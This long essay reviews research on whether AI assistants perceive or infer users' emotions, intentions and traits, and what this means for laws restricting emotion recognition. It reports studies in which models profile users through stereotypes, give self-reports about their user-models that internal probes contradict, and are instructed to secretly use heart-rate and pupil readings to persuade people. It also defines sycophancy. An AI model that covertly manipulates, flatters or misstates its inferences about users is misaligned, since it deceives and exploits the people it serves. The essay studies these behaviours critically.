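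Shannon Spaulding thinks the dispute over whether we perceive or infer other people's feelings is at an impasse because the two sides mean different things by "inference". Spaulding's *On Direct Social Perception* lists five meanings, from loosest to strictest: any computation below the level of awareness, statistical processing, the use of information from beyond the senses, reasoning from premises, and conscious deliberation. Those who say we infer feelings usually have one of the looser meanings in mind, while those who say we perceive them have one of the stricter ones, so both can be right about the same person hearing the same caller. A legal exemption for "perception" would be open to the same disagreement.

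Spaulding suggests asking instead which beliefs about other minds count as basic perceptual beliefs, meaning ones that need no support from other beliefs. On the account she adopts, such a belief comes from a system that takes its input from the sense organs, doesn't let the person deliberate over that input, uses no conscious beliefs, and develops through an ordinary mix of learning and innate constraints. She thinks beliefs about present anger and the intention in a reaching hand qualify. Beliefs about jealousy as a standing disposition or a plan to vote next month do not, because they depend on beliefs about how someone would act on other occasions. In *On Whether We Can See Intentions* she concludes that the claim that we see intentions is either banal or highly implausible. Osler (2016) replies that Spaulding hasn't shown that the list of basic perceptual beliefs must be so short, and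 that even the short list isn't banal.

These conditions separate seeing from reasoning in people, but not in software that produces all its outputs in the same way. If a microphone counts as a sense organ and training as ordinary learning, a voice classifier meets the conditions more easily than any human being, because it never deliberates and presumably has no conscious beliefs. It would meet them whatever it had learned to output, including the odds that the caller will stay for a discount. A law based on these conditions would therefore not give legislators the line they probably want, which would let an assistant register a present outburst but not conclude that a customer is short-tempered or plans to leave.

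### What adapting to an angry face shows

Experiments may help settle some of this dispute. In *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, Ned Block (2023) looks for the boundary mainly using adaptation, the temporary change in perception that follows long exposure. Someone who stares at a photograph of an angry face for a minute and then glances at a face midway between anger and fear will tend to see fear. After a minute with the fearful face, the same middle picture looks angry. Block argues that perception adapts in this way and thinking doesn't. In speech, repeating certain syllables changes how people hear a sound on the border between "gift" and "kift", and the change is the same size at the "gift" end, which makes a real word, as at the "kift" end, which doesn't.

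The perception of emotion in voices also adapts, though less consistently. In *Adaptation Aftereffects in Vocal Emotion Perception Elicited by Expressive Faces and Voices*, listeners exposed to angry female voices judged ambiguous female voices differently from listeners exposed to happy ones. With male test voices, the difference appeared at only one of the five levels of blending.

It is hard to know exactly what has adapted. Dickinson and Badcock (2013), in *On the hierarchical inheritance of aftereffects in the visual system*, found that adaptation to the angle of the mouth was enough to account for the change from happy to sad in the faces they used. In the terms of the five descriptions, the viewers may have adapted to something closer to the decibel reading than to the anger. Mouth angle can't explain every aftereffect, since *Seeing a Face in a Crowd of Emotional Voices* reports some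 that carry over from one sense to another.

Phillips and Firestone (2023), in *Visual adaptation and the purpose of perception*, raise a different doubt. After a minute of looking at angry faces, people may see the next face as before but need stronger signs of anger before they call it angry. Thinking can show similar effects. People who try to produce random digits rarely say "5" twice in a row, and one model explains this by a mechanism much like adaptation. The timing of the aftereffect gives Block some support, because Burton, Jeffery and colleagues (2016), in *The Timecourse of Expression Aftereffects*, found that it builds up and fades in the same pattern as simpler visual aftereffects. But Block warns against concluding that recognising emotion is purely perceptual.

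What viewers know also seems to affect how they perceive expressions. Wincenciak, Palumbo and colleagues (2022), in *Are adaptation aftereffects for facial emotional expressions affected by prior knowledge*, photographed actors showing joy and anger, either after working themselves into the emotion or while faking it. They matched the two kinds of picture for apparent intensity and made sure that viewers knew which were fake. The fake expressions produced smaller aftereffects, whether viewers had looked at them for half a second, five seconds or eight. So viewers' beliefs about what the actor felt influenced a process that is supposed to be perceptual. This counts against the claim that knowledge doesn't change how an angry expression looks, although even the "genuine" expressions were posed.

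Results of this kind wouldn't settle how a regulator should classify software. The review *Seeing fast and thinking slow* raises the question of whether Block's markers extend to artificial systems but doesn't answer it. An engineer could play a voice model a minute of shouting and check whether it then rates an ordinary caller as unusually calm. If it did, that would show that earlier audio affects later labels, which is unsurprising in a model whose input includes the whole call, but not that the model perceived the caller's calm rather than inferring it.

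Even a clear line between perception and inference would not address either complaint about emotion recognition. A mistaken perception can do as much harm as a mistaken inference, and a company can exploit anger equally well whether its software perceived it or inferred it.

### "It's cold in here"

Typed chat has no face or voice to perceive, so direct perception is little help there. The argument that an assistant must attribute mental states is also strongest for typed chat, because that argument rests on what understanding language involves.

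Paul Grice's 1957 article "Meaning" distinguishes the way spots mean measles, which doesn't require anyone to mean anything by them, from the way a speaker means something by a remark. Roughly, the speaker intends the remark to produce a belief or other response in the hearer, and intends this to happen partly because the hearer recognises that intention. On this account, to understand a remark is to recognise an intention, which is a mental state.

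Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson built relevance theory partly on this idea. They separate the intention to inform someone of something from the further intention to make it plain that one is trying to inform them. They treat comprehension as a specialised form of mind-reading, in which the hearer follows the easiest line of interpretation and stops at the first one that makes the remark worth the attention it asks for. When someone tells a home assistant that controls the heating "It's cold in here", the process might go like this:

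1. The words alone say only that the temperature is low somewhere.
2. "Here" must be the room the speaker is in, and "cold" must mean cold for a living room, since a freezer at the same temperature would be warm.
3. The assistant already has a thermometer reading, so the remark is hardly worth making as news.
4. It is worth making if the speaker wants the room to be warmer and knows that the assistant can see to it.
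5. The assistant turns up the heating, or offers to.

The same sentence may express approval when someone says it while stepping into a wine cellar. The different setting changes the fourth step, which is about what the speaker wants.

Understanding "Can you pass the salt?" takes the same kind of inference, but through different steps, which John Searle set out in "Indirect Speech Acts" (1975). Taken literally, the question is about the hearer's ability. The speaker can see that the hearer is physically able to pass the salt and has little reason to ask about that at dinner, so the speaker probably has some further purpose. Asking someone to do something makes sense only if they can do it, and people at dinner commonly want salt. The hearer concludes that the question is a request and passes the salt instead of just answering "Yes, I can."

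A system can answer some requests without attributing goals to people. "Can you" is such a routine way of asking that a programmer could write a rule turning "Can you pass X?" into "Pass X", and a phone menu can cancel a subscription when the caller presses 3. These systems work because somebody decided in advance what each input would count as. They fail when people can use the same words to ask for different things. A tailor who asks "Can you lift your arm?" is making a request, while a doctor may also be asking whether the patient is able to. An assistant that responds correctly in both cases has to keep track of what the speaker wants, and whoever drafts the ban would have trouble explaining why that doesn't count as attributing a goal.

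Grice's account may also overstate what understanding requires. Small children respond sensibly to requests long before they can reason explicitly about other people's beliefs, so understanding probably doesn't require reasoning through layers of intentions about intentions. Even so, an assistant for open-ended conversation needs some grasp of what its users want. That is a problem for any rule that lists intentions alongside emotions, as the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition does.

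### What people convey and what they reveal

One could reply that the assistant has to recognise only the intention that the user is openly asking it to recognise. Working out that someone wants the heating on is different from working out that they are lonely, or that they would pay more if pressed. Grice's article offers a basis for this distinction. A spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure, as spots are of measles. An onlooker can also learn of someone's displeasure from a deliberate frown, but does so by taking the frown as an attempt to show it.

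A user *conveys* what they intend the assistant to recognise they are communicating, including what they imply without saying. They *reveal* anything else the assistant could work out from how, when or why they said it. A customer who types "I'm furious" conveys anger. A customer who types a misspelled request to cancel at 3 a.m. conveys a wish to cancel, and may also reveal that they are drunk, unable to sleep or typing on a small keyboard.

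This line fits the two complaints about emotion recognition better than the line between perception and inference does. People have a good deal of control over what they convey, so a company that acts on it is using information the customer chose to give. Mistakes about what someone meant to convey are also easier to correct. If the assistant turns up the heating and the user says "no, I meant the weather", that more or less settles the matter, whereas a user who says they aren't really angry may not be believed.

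The distinction between conveying an emotion and revealing it unintentionally does not sort signals into permitted and forbidden ones, because the same signal can do either. A caller who says "Fine. Just cancel it" 8 decibels louder than before may want the company to notice their annoyance, or may be struggling to keep their temper and hoping nobody hears. Deciding whether the caller conveyed anger requires a judgement about what they meant by the loudness, and an assistant can't make that judgement without considering that the caller may be angry.

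Tone is also evidence of what the words mean. "Great, another form" can be a complaint or thanks depending on how it is said, so an assistant that ignores tone will sometimes misunderstand what people are openly telling it. A rule based on this distinction could limit what the assistant then concludes, stores or uses, but it couldn't simply exclude the audio.

Ordinary help often involves inferring more than people convey. James Allen and Raymond Perrault's 1980 paper "Analyzing Intention in Utterances" modelled the clerk at a railway information desk. When a traveller asks what time the Montreal train leaves, the clerk gives the time and also the gate, which the traveller didn't ask for. Their system produced such answers by working out the traveller's probable plan, which is to catch the train, and looking for obstacles to it. Few travellers would mind, and many would think a clerk who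 withheld the gate number obtuse. A company's retention department also works out that a customer probably plans to leave and looks for obstacles to that plan, but the company wants to keep those obstacles in place.

In other cases, people may need help with something they haven't conveyed at all. Someone might write that they have just lost their job and then ask which bridges in the city are the highest. An assistant that responded only to what they meant to convey would say it was sorry to hear about the job and list the bridges.

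## What do chat assistants already work out about their users?

An assistant that answers the question about bridges with concern has inferred something its user did not say. How often and how well assistants do this depends partly on whether one looks at what they write, what they store or their internal activity. A rule against emotion labels in customer files would cover a saved note that a caller was annoyed, and perhaps a message saying so from one model to another, but not the numbers inside a model that make its reply more apologetic.

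### What models can say when someone asks

Most of the evidence about written output concerns lasting traits rather than passing moods. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer personal attributes from people's public Reddit profiles with high accuracy. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested whether a model could do the same with private chats after removing messages in which users identified themselves. They analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had also stated their age, gender and country. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, first discarded every message in which it found self-identifying phrases such as "As a single mother". It then guessed the users' personal attributes from the remaining messages.

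The results in the table are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. A high score means the model found most members of each group and rarely put other people in it.

| What the model guessed | Always choosing the commonest group | Conventional classifier | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Some of these inferences took little insight. Many Brazilians wrote in Portuguese, which the filter did not remove, and the language model barely beat the conventional classifier at predicting age. But when the model got someone's gender or country right, the first 5% of their history was typically enough.

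The model mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in other countries, often the United States or Britain, and didn't correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of its explanations and found the same few stereotypes in them: technical questions come from men, technical skill and fluent English come from the West, and up-to-date interests come from the young. A model's explanation isn't always the real cause of its answer, but these errors are the kind those stereotypes would produce. Both complaints about emotion recognition apply to trait inference too, because it invades the privacy of users who fit the stereotypes, such as a young male programmer, and misdescribes those who don't, such as a female programmer of 50.

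Users also disclose a good deal about their moods without the assistant having to infer anything. Of the 1.24 million messages in the full collection, 34.5% contained personal information, and the model classified 11.6% of those as being about mental state, personality or mood, which is roughly 50,000 messages, or one in 25. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers instructed the model to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise, so it could have counted a novelist asking how grief feels as grieving.

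Personality is closer to a mental state than nationality is, and models infer it less accurately. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users, who also took a standard personality test. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into three classes on each of the "Big Five" traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion and openness. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the best accuracy was 61%, that conscientiousness was the hardest trait to predict, and that longer histories helped.

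The classifiers beat guessing only in some cases. One of the better results was for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline was one in three, the classifier would label 48% of people correctly.

Cögendez and colleagues trained a classifier to measure what someone holding the logs could learn, rather than what ChatGPT concludes during a chat. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) comes closer to measuring the latter. It had GPT-4 rate the personalities of people who had talked to a GPT-4 chatbot. When the chatbot was told to draw out information relevant to personality, the ratings correlated with people's own ratings at 0.44 on average. When it behaved as an ordinary assistant, the correlation was 0.12. For comparison, *Large Language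 Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) reports an average correlation of 0.29 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reading Facebook posts.

Squaring the two chatbot figures shows that the probing conversations accounted for about 20% of the differences between people's personalities, and the ordinary ones for just over 1%. GPT-4 is old, and a current model with months of a user's history would presumably do better than it did in either case. The gap matters more than either percentage, because a company decides whether its assistant answers questions or asks friendly ones of its own.

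Researchers now run this kind of profiling on off-the-shelf commercial models. The system in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to infer a person's personality, values, relationships and goals from their own ChatGPT history. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) examines user records that list an agreeableness score, which is a judgement about a person, alongside the number of words in their latest message. The instructions in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tell the model to summarise the emotional tone of what someone said before scoring their traits, so a trait rating can start from a reading of mood. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) builds personality profiles from public chat logs but warns against treating them as reliable assessments of individual users.

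Tests of emotional intelligence and theory of mind measure a different ability. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and feelings to others. In a classic test item, a child puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, somebody moves it, and the model has to say where the child will look. An emotional-intelligence item might describe a colleague who has just missed a promotion, and the model has to say what they probably feel or what would help. In both cases the test supplies all the relevant facts, and an answer key fixes what counts as correct. A high-scoring model can work out how people in described situations usually think and feel, which it needs to do to summarise a novel or advise a manager. Its score is little evidence of whether it can tell what a particular caller feels from four curt words, because no one has written down the caller's situation and there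 is no answer key.

### What ChatGPT saves

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT's saved memories, which are notes that outlast the conversations they came from. The researchers asked users to request a copy of their own data, as European data protection law entitles them to do. Eighty people donated their histories, and 65 of them had saved memories, 2,050 in all.

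According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation limits ChatGPT's memory to things that will be useful later, such as preferences, recurring tasks and facts that users ask it to keep. ChatGPT is not meant to save short-lived facts, overly personal details or sensitive data such as health information unless the user asks. OpenAI also tells users that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, and Dash and colleagues found that nearly all memories arose this way. They searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember" or "store" and found them in only 4% of cases. They would have missed requests worded differently, but probably not many.

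GPT-4o then sorted the memories by content, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. About 52% contained something about the user's mind. The breakdown below covers only those memories, and one memory can fall into several categories.

| Mental state in the memory | Share of psychological memories |
|---|---|
| Desires, including preferences and goals | 73% |
| Intentions | 16% |
| Emotions | 14% |
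| Beliefs | 11% |

Emotions therefore appear in roughly 150 memories, about 7% of the total. One records that a user has been feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another that a user fears failure, especially in career decisions. The memories also record users' circumstances. One user relies on ChatGPT for advice because they can't easily see their doctors and are short of money, which could interest a company with something to sell.

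Dash and colleagues read the low share of emotions as support for OpenAI's stated preference for durable facts. That seems right, but the low share helps a ban on emotion inference less than it might appear. A wish to leave is a desire rather than an emotion, and a retention department would rather have a record of that wish than of passing irritation. Sensitive information was also stored despite the policy, with about 35% of participants having health information in their memories. This count is less reliable than the one for psychological information, because GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on the legal categories, compared with 93% on mental states.

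On average, 84% of the words in a ChatGPT memory appear somewhere in the user's history. The paper's abstract presents this figure as the share of memories directly grounded in what users said, but the history includes earlier memories, so one memory can count as grounds for the next. The overlap with only the message that triggered the memory is 47%. In a more informative check of how much ChatGPT inferred, GPT-4o classified 77% of the memories as stated by users outright or in other words, 14% as following logically from what they had said, and 9% as having weak support or none.

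Most memories record what users conveyed, but a minority contain inferences. When someone asked for bands like Nirvana, the assistant stored the memory "User likes Nirvana." When someone asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, it stored that they wanted to improve their energy levels by changing their diet. These inferences are harmless, and a shop assistant would have made them too, but would usually have forgotten them by the evening.

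Designers can also tell a system to leave moods out of its lasting record. *PGMem* (2026), a research design for long-term memory, instructs the model to save something as a trait only if it would still be true of the user "in general", not if it describes a momentary feeling. But the design also stores states and episodes separately, and checks whether they support or contradict each new trait. Three annoyed phone calls could therefore lead the system to record that the user tends to lose patience. A rule about present emotions might not cover that record, because it doesn't describe what the user is feeling now.

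### How a probe works

To find a user model that the assistant has neither written down nor saved, researchers need access to the numbers it computes. For every token it processes, a language model produces a long list of numbers at each of its layers, which are the successive stages of its computation. In Llama-2-Chat-13B each list has 5,120 entries. A probe takes one of these lists as its input. To build a probe for "this user is an older adult", a researcher would:

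1. collect conversations with users whose age group the researcher knows;
2. run each conversation through the model and save the list from one layer at one token, often the last;
3. multiply each number by a weight, add up the results, and adjust the weights until the total is high for older adults and low for everyone else;
4. test the weights on conversations that played no part in step 3.

A standard formula turns the total into a probability:

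p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

Here x is the list of numbers, θ is the list of weights, and θ·x is the total from step 3. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 3 gives about 95%. The probe does not change the language model. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the list by weighting and adding its numbers, but not whether the model uses that information.

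Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used this method to read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no suitable set of real chats with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama generate conversations, with instructions such as to make sure that a conversation reflected that the user was male. Their probes therefore learned to recognise the way language models imitate the speech of men, teenagers or poor people. This may partly explain why a classifier given only the wording did almost as well.

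Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence in another experiment, where they changed the model's internal activity as well as reading it. While the model worked on its reply, they added a list of numbers that represented one kind of user. They asked 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and had GPT-4 judge which of two replies fitted which kind of user. The replies shifted as intended for 93 to 100% of the questions. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the unaltered model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights.

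A word counter can't produce an effect like that, so the model evidently responds to this kind of information when its activity contains it. But the researchers put the information there themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had inferred that any real user was poor.

They also built a prototype that displayed the probes' readings next to the chat, with a percentage for each attribute and arrows that let users correct it. The 19 people who tried it, mostly students and researchers, liked seeing the readings and found them helpful for exposing biased answers. No widely used assistant seems to offer anything similar.

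### What a model takes its user to be

A probe trained on people's true ages or genders is designed to detect those true attributes, but a model can infer the wrong ones and act on them. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, published by the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore try to recover what the model infers about the user, which they call its *revealed belief* and identify from its behaviour. If someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model may give the rate for the euro, and it may answer "Paris" when asked for the capital. Someone who mentions the Shibuya Crossing gets answers suited to Japan. Consistent answers like these suggest that the model has inferred a nationality, whether or not it is correct.

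The researchers then trained a second copy of the model, which they call a decoder, to answer questions in plain English about the first copy's internal activity, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Unlike a set of probes, the decoder can also handle attributes that were not in its training data.

On real conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder matched users' actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, so it was better at detecting what the model assumed than what was true, as its makers intended. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder was right about users' gender 47% of the time, compared with 26% or 6% for asking the model, depending on the format of the question. An assistant's denial that it has formed any view of its user is therefore weak evidence that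 it hasn't, and Choi and colleagues suspect that asking will become less reliable as models grow more capable.

Revealed beliefs are hard to establish. When the researchers asked the smaller model to write a story about the user, the main character was nearly always a woman, whatever the conversation had been about. They settled on asking for an imaginary obituary and the fact box of an imaginary Wikipedia biography, but these requests worked only for gender and only with the smaller model. Gender is also much easier to establish than mood, because it has few possible values and stays the same throughout a conversation, whereas someone can go from hopeful to furious between two messages.

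### Whose emotion does the model represent?

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best evidence about emotions in particular. Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns for 171 emotions in the model's internal activity without labelling any real users. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, about 205,000 in total, and recorded its activity on them. They then averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The resulting pattern for "angry" is how the model's activity differs when a text involves anger.

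The stories only helped the researchers find patterns that the model already had, probably from learning to predict text. The researchers presume that models learn patterns for hunger, tiredness and physical discomfort in the same way. A developer who wanted a model without such patterns would have to work against the training rather than leave out a component.

To find out whose emotion the patterns track, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages that call for a reply in a different mood from the user's. In one, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing to worry about. The researchers found almost no correlation (0.11) between the patterns at the end of each message and those just before the model's reply. The "loving" pattern rose before the reply in every case, whatever the user seemed to feel. So the model represents the user's emotion separately from the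 one that suits its reply.

The model's two sets of patterns, one for whoever is speaking and one for the other party, have almost nothing in common numerically. A probe that finds the user's anger while the model is processing the user's message would therefore largely miss it once the model starts to reply, because the user is then the other party.

An emotion expressed early in a message can affect how a model represents later text that doesn't mention it. In one pair of messages, a user says things with their partner have been "really hard" lately in one and "really good" in the other, then describes plans for an anniversary party in identical words. In the model's later layers, the emotional difference was still present in the sentence about the party, and just before the reply the "happy" pattern was much stronger in the "really good" version.

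Even so, the researchers found no pattern that keeps representing a user's unhappiness throughout a conversation. They trained a classifier to look for one on invented dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases when the speaker was hiding it and in 39% when the speaker was on a neutral topic, compared with about 7% by chance. But it failed on ordinary documents, where the passages that triggered it most strongly contained little discernible emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues.

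Sofroniew and colleagues think it more likely that the model draws on the earlier text whenever an emotion becomes relevant. If they are right, the conversation itself is the record of how the user feels, and a regulator would have no separate record to order deleted.

### What a voice adds

The models described so far worked from text. If a caller says "Fine. Just cancel it," a transcript records four words. GLM-4-Voice, an open speech model, turns sound into 12.5 tokens a second, so its language model receives about 25 tokens if the caller takes two seconds to say them. Those tokens must encode the words, but they can also encode some of the pitch and pacing that a transcript leaves out.

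Dindar and colleagues built Sympatheia on top of GLM-4-Voice and, unlike the general models, designed it around emotion. As well as the user's voice, it can take in two numbers between −1 and 1. *Valence* is how pleasant the user's state is, and *arousal* is how agitated or energetic it is. Anger, for example, has low valence and high arousal. The numbers can come from a webcam, an eye tracker, or sensors on the scalp, chest or skin. If a face classifier puts the chance of anger at 70% and of a neutral state at 30%, the system places the user 70% of the way from neutral to angry. Users can also supply the numbers themselves by describing or selecting a mood, in which case the system infers nothing they didn't mean to convey.

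The two numbers appear in the model's instructions as a line of plain text headed "User emotion". To teach the model to act on them, Dindar and colleagues had a language model generate 500 emotionally neutral queries, each with a different reply for each of 12 emotions, and had a speech model voice them. Because all 12 replies answered the same query, the model could determine which one was wanted only from the numbers.

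A general-purpose speech model can also respond sensitively to emotion without such a design. On queries spoken with obvious emotion, Sympatheia's replies scored 4.74 for empathy and those of Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model, scored 4.69. A version of Qwen3-Omni did the scoring and may have favoured its own replies. Human listeners heard a larger gap, rating Sympatheia 3.86 and Qwen3-Omni 3.32 for emotional appropriateness. The special design helped more on neutral queries, where the voice revealed little and the intended emotion came mainly from the extra numbers. The automated scores on those queries were 4.37 for Sympatheia and 2.59 for Qwen3-Omni.

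An inspector could easily find the line headed "User emotion" and have the company delete it. The model would then lose the input from the webcam and the sensors, but it could still infer the user's state from their voice. Dindar and colleagues left the line out of a third of the emotional examples during training so that the model would learn to do this from speech alone.

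## Does knowing the user's state make an assistant more persuasive or more flattering?

Deleting the line headed "User emotion" protects people only if an assistant can use its contents to harm them. An assistant might use what it knows about someone's state to talk them into something or to tell them what they want to hear. Researchers have tested both, but in most of the persuasion experiments they gave the model facts such as age and political party, and in only a few did they give it anything like a mood.

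### Arguing with a profile in hand

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in short timed debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person's opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent also received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

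When GPT-4 had those six facts, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked the facts. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22% over the same human baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Giving human opponents the facts did not make them measurably more persuasive.

The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The facts appeared to raise the odds by 49%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 can out-argue people when it has the facts, but it doesn't establish that the facts made it more persuasive.

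*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with far more data. In these, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. For others, the researchers also used nine demographic and political facts, either to train the model or to choose its replies. The table compares the average gain in persuasion from this personal information with the gains from other changes.

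| Change tested by Hackenburg and colleagues | Extra shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue from facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a model that predicts persuasion (two open models) | 2.32 |
| Replacing GPT-4o from August 2024 with the March 2025 version | 3.50 |

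No method of personalisation added more than one point, in conversations that shifted opinions by about nine points on average.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Salvi and colleagues held only 150 debates with each version of GPT-4, too few for their estimate to rule out a small effect. The formats may also matter. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so a profile gave it information it had little chance to learn otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations averaged seven turns, and a participant who objects to a policy because of its cost shows even an unpersonalised model which argument to address. Their 0.43 points is therefore the effect of adding a profile to what participants reveal in conversation.

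The method in the fourth row of the table matters for a ban because it resembles the forecast that a caller will stay for a discount. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the dialogue so far, how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. The procedure involves no explicit label for an emotion, yet in the open models it added about five times as much persuasion as personal information did overall. Some of the gain probably came from favouring replies with more facts rather than from suiting the individual, since the chosen replies contained more checkable claims. With commercial models the procedure added only about 0.6 points.

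Demographic facts may be a poor guide to what persuades someone. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, report that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones across seven small studies with a total of 1,788 participants. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agree that their null result with demographic tailoring doesn't show that personalisation fails, and they expect other experiments to find that it has advantages.

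Poorly tailored messages can be less persuasive than generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared appeals for donations and found that personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones. A company that acts on poor guesses about its customers may therefore bear some of the consequences, which gives it a reason to guess better.

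Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found that even correct tailoring could reduce persuasion. Their 407 participants read that experts had recommended a risk budget for an invented city's flood barrier. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, making the same prepared points to everyone. It was most persuasive when it used a neutral tone and didn't refer to the participant's background. Explaining the points through someone's job or hobby made it less persuasive, and so did adding greetings, praise and emojis, but combining the two restored the effect.

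The assistant announced its tailoring ("Let me explain it based on your background in..."), so a system that tailored quietly might have been more persuasive. But in every version, even the one where the assistant knew nothing about the participants, most of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat.

### Supplying a state of mind

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) varied whether a persuader could see what the other person knew and wanted or had to find out by asking. This information is closer to a mental state than age or political party is. The persuader, either a person or OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (released in April 2025), had to get the other person to choose one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to reveal. The table gives the share of games the persuaders won.

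| Who had to be convinced | o3, states hidden | o3, states shown | People, states hidden | People, states shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that responds only to relevant facts | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| A person playing an assigned role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| A person with their own views | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, which volunteered nothing, o3 failed unless it could see the states. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and gave away about twice as much information. It persuaded people much more easily. With participants who held their own views, o3 asked fewer than one question per game about what they knew or wanted, put forward about five facts, and still won 43% of the time. So a model can persuade people without first working out what they know or want.

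Judging by the 94%, seeing those states may still help a great deal, but that figure comes from 18 games and the 43% from 23. The researchers had excluded more than half of the games, mostly because a participant's first choice didn't fit their survey answers, and the difference was no longer significant under looser exclusion rules. If the difference is real, it matters more for stored memories than for voices, because the persuader saw survey answers about what people wanted, and wants are also the most common mental states in ChatGPT's saved memories. A ban on inferring emotions would not cover wants in either the survey answers or the memories.

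*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a mood. Its 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset that could measure heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they had chosen themselves. In some conversations, the chatbot received the measurements after each turn and was told to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In others, it received neither the measurements nor the instructions. Participants wore the same headset throughout and learned only halfway through that the chatbot could use its readings.

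Before they learned this, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole experiment, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

These are large effects for such a small study, and they may have little to do with reading emotions correctly. Wei and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot's guesses were right. The chatbot received the measurements and the instructions either together or not at all, so the instructions could have caused some of the effects, though in a pilot test they rarely produced visible adaptation to emotion without the measurements. The chatbot also asked questions less often when it had the measurements. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them, so participants may have been responding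 to a more assertive opponent. A useful control would have been to give the chatbot somebody else's heart rate. If that had produced the same effects, the harm would come from the change in style, and a rule against accurate emotion reading would not prevent it.

Participants also rated the chatbot as less persuasive after learning about the sensing, but they always learned about it in the second half of the session, when they may have been tired of arguing. Disclosure didn't make the adaptation easier to spot. One participant said of the signal, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

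All of these experiments test whether a model argues better when it knows more about its listener. A retention department can also use a caller's raised voice to choose who gets an offer, and the experiments don't test that. The small effect of personalisation on political opinions is therefore weak reassurance for a caller who wants to cancel.

### Agreeing with an opinion and responding to a feeling

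Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or harms their interests. Much of it requires no insight into the user's state. If someone asks for the capital of France and says they think it is London, an assistant can agree based only on those words. But to go easy on a mistake because the person seems miserable, the assistant has to notice the misery.

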